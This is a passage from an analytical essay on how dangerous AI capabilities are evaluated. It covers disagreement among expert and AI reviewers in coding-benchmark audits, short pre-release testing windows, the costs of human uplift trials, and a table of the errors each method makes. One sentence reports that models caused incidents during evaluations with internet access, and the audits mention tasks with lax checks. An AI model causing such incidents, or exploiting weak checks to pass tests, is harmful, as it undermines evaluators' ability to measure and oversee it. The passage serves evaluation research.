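### Expert disagreement, time and money

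After a trial, someone still has to decide how much help is significant. The closest available measurements of disagreement come from easier judgements. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, reviewers had to decide whether a coding task was fair, and they could run the code to find out. The engineers still judged 49 more tasks broken than the agents' review did, and they named lax checks as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agents' review. The reviews agreed better on whether the flagged tasks were broken at all, since "not broken" was not the engineers' most common answer for any of them.

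Biologists cannot test a model's advice to see whether it works, at least when the subject is a weapon, so they would probably disagree more than the engineers did. AI judges are cheaper but not yet an obvious replacement. Business Standard reports that in TASTE, an Anthropic test of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, a model agreed with experienced researchers in 60 per cent of cases. Judging research proposals is a different task, so this result is only a reason not to assume that an AI judge would agree with biologists.

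The time available is often much too short for the best methods. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. An eight-week trial cannot fit in that time. Evaluators could test an earlier version of the model and argue that the new one is similar, but the most important cases are those where the new model is much better.

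Safety precautions can slow testing as well. After its models caused incidents during evaluations, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access. This was sensible, but it left the company with less evidence about how its models behave online, where a real cyber attack would take place.

Fixed tests also take a lot of work to build. Choosing the problems for SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 expert reviews, and the two audits took at least 2,200 more. But once a test exists, any number of developers can use it, whereas each new trial needs new participants. If everyone in the novice trial had attended all 39 four-hour sessions, they would have spent nearly 24,000 hours in total, and the trial also needed staff and equipment. Kaplow described the same difference in effort between rules and open-ended legal standards.

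### The errors each choice makes

The table arranges the errors by their effect on a release decision. The entries on coding and puzzle tests apply to dangerous abilities only by analogy.

| Error | Fixed tests | Wider methods |
|---|---|---|
| Missed danger | A faulty question or a basic harness makes a capable model score too low. A single-question test ends before the harmful reply. | A small trial misses real help. Hong and colleagues could not exclude an increase of more than two and a half times. |
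| False alarm | High scores on written questions suggest more practical help than novices get. | Cautious experts treat legitimate help as dangerous, or a regulator acts on the worst case that an uncertain trial allows. |
| Delay | Experts have to build and check a replacement. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after five months. | A trial takes eight weeks in the laboratory and months more to analyse, while evaluators may have two weeks. |
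| Incomparable results | METR's estimates for one model ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours. Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent. | Researchers define uplift differently, and simulated conversations vary in length and direction. |

Nobody can yet fill in the first two rows with real rates. That would take a group of models already known to be dangerous or safe, and none exists, so the earlier example of a test combined with a review had to use invented catch rates. Incomparable results are much better documented and probably the easiest error to reduce. METR and ARC Prize each published every score along with the choice that produced it, which took little effort and let readers see what they were comparing.
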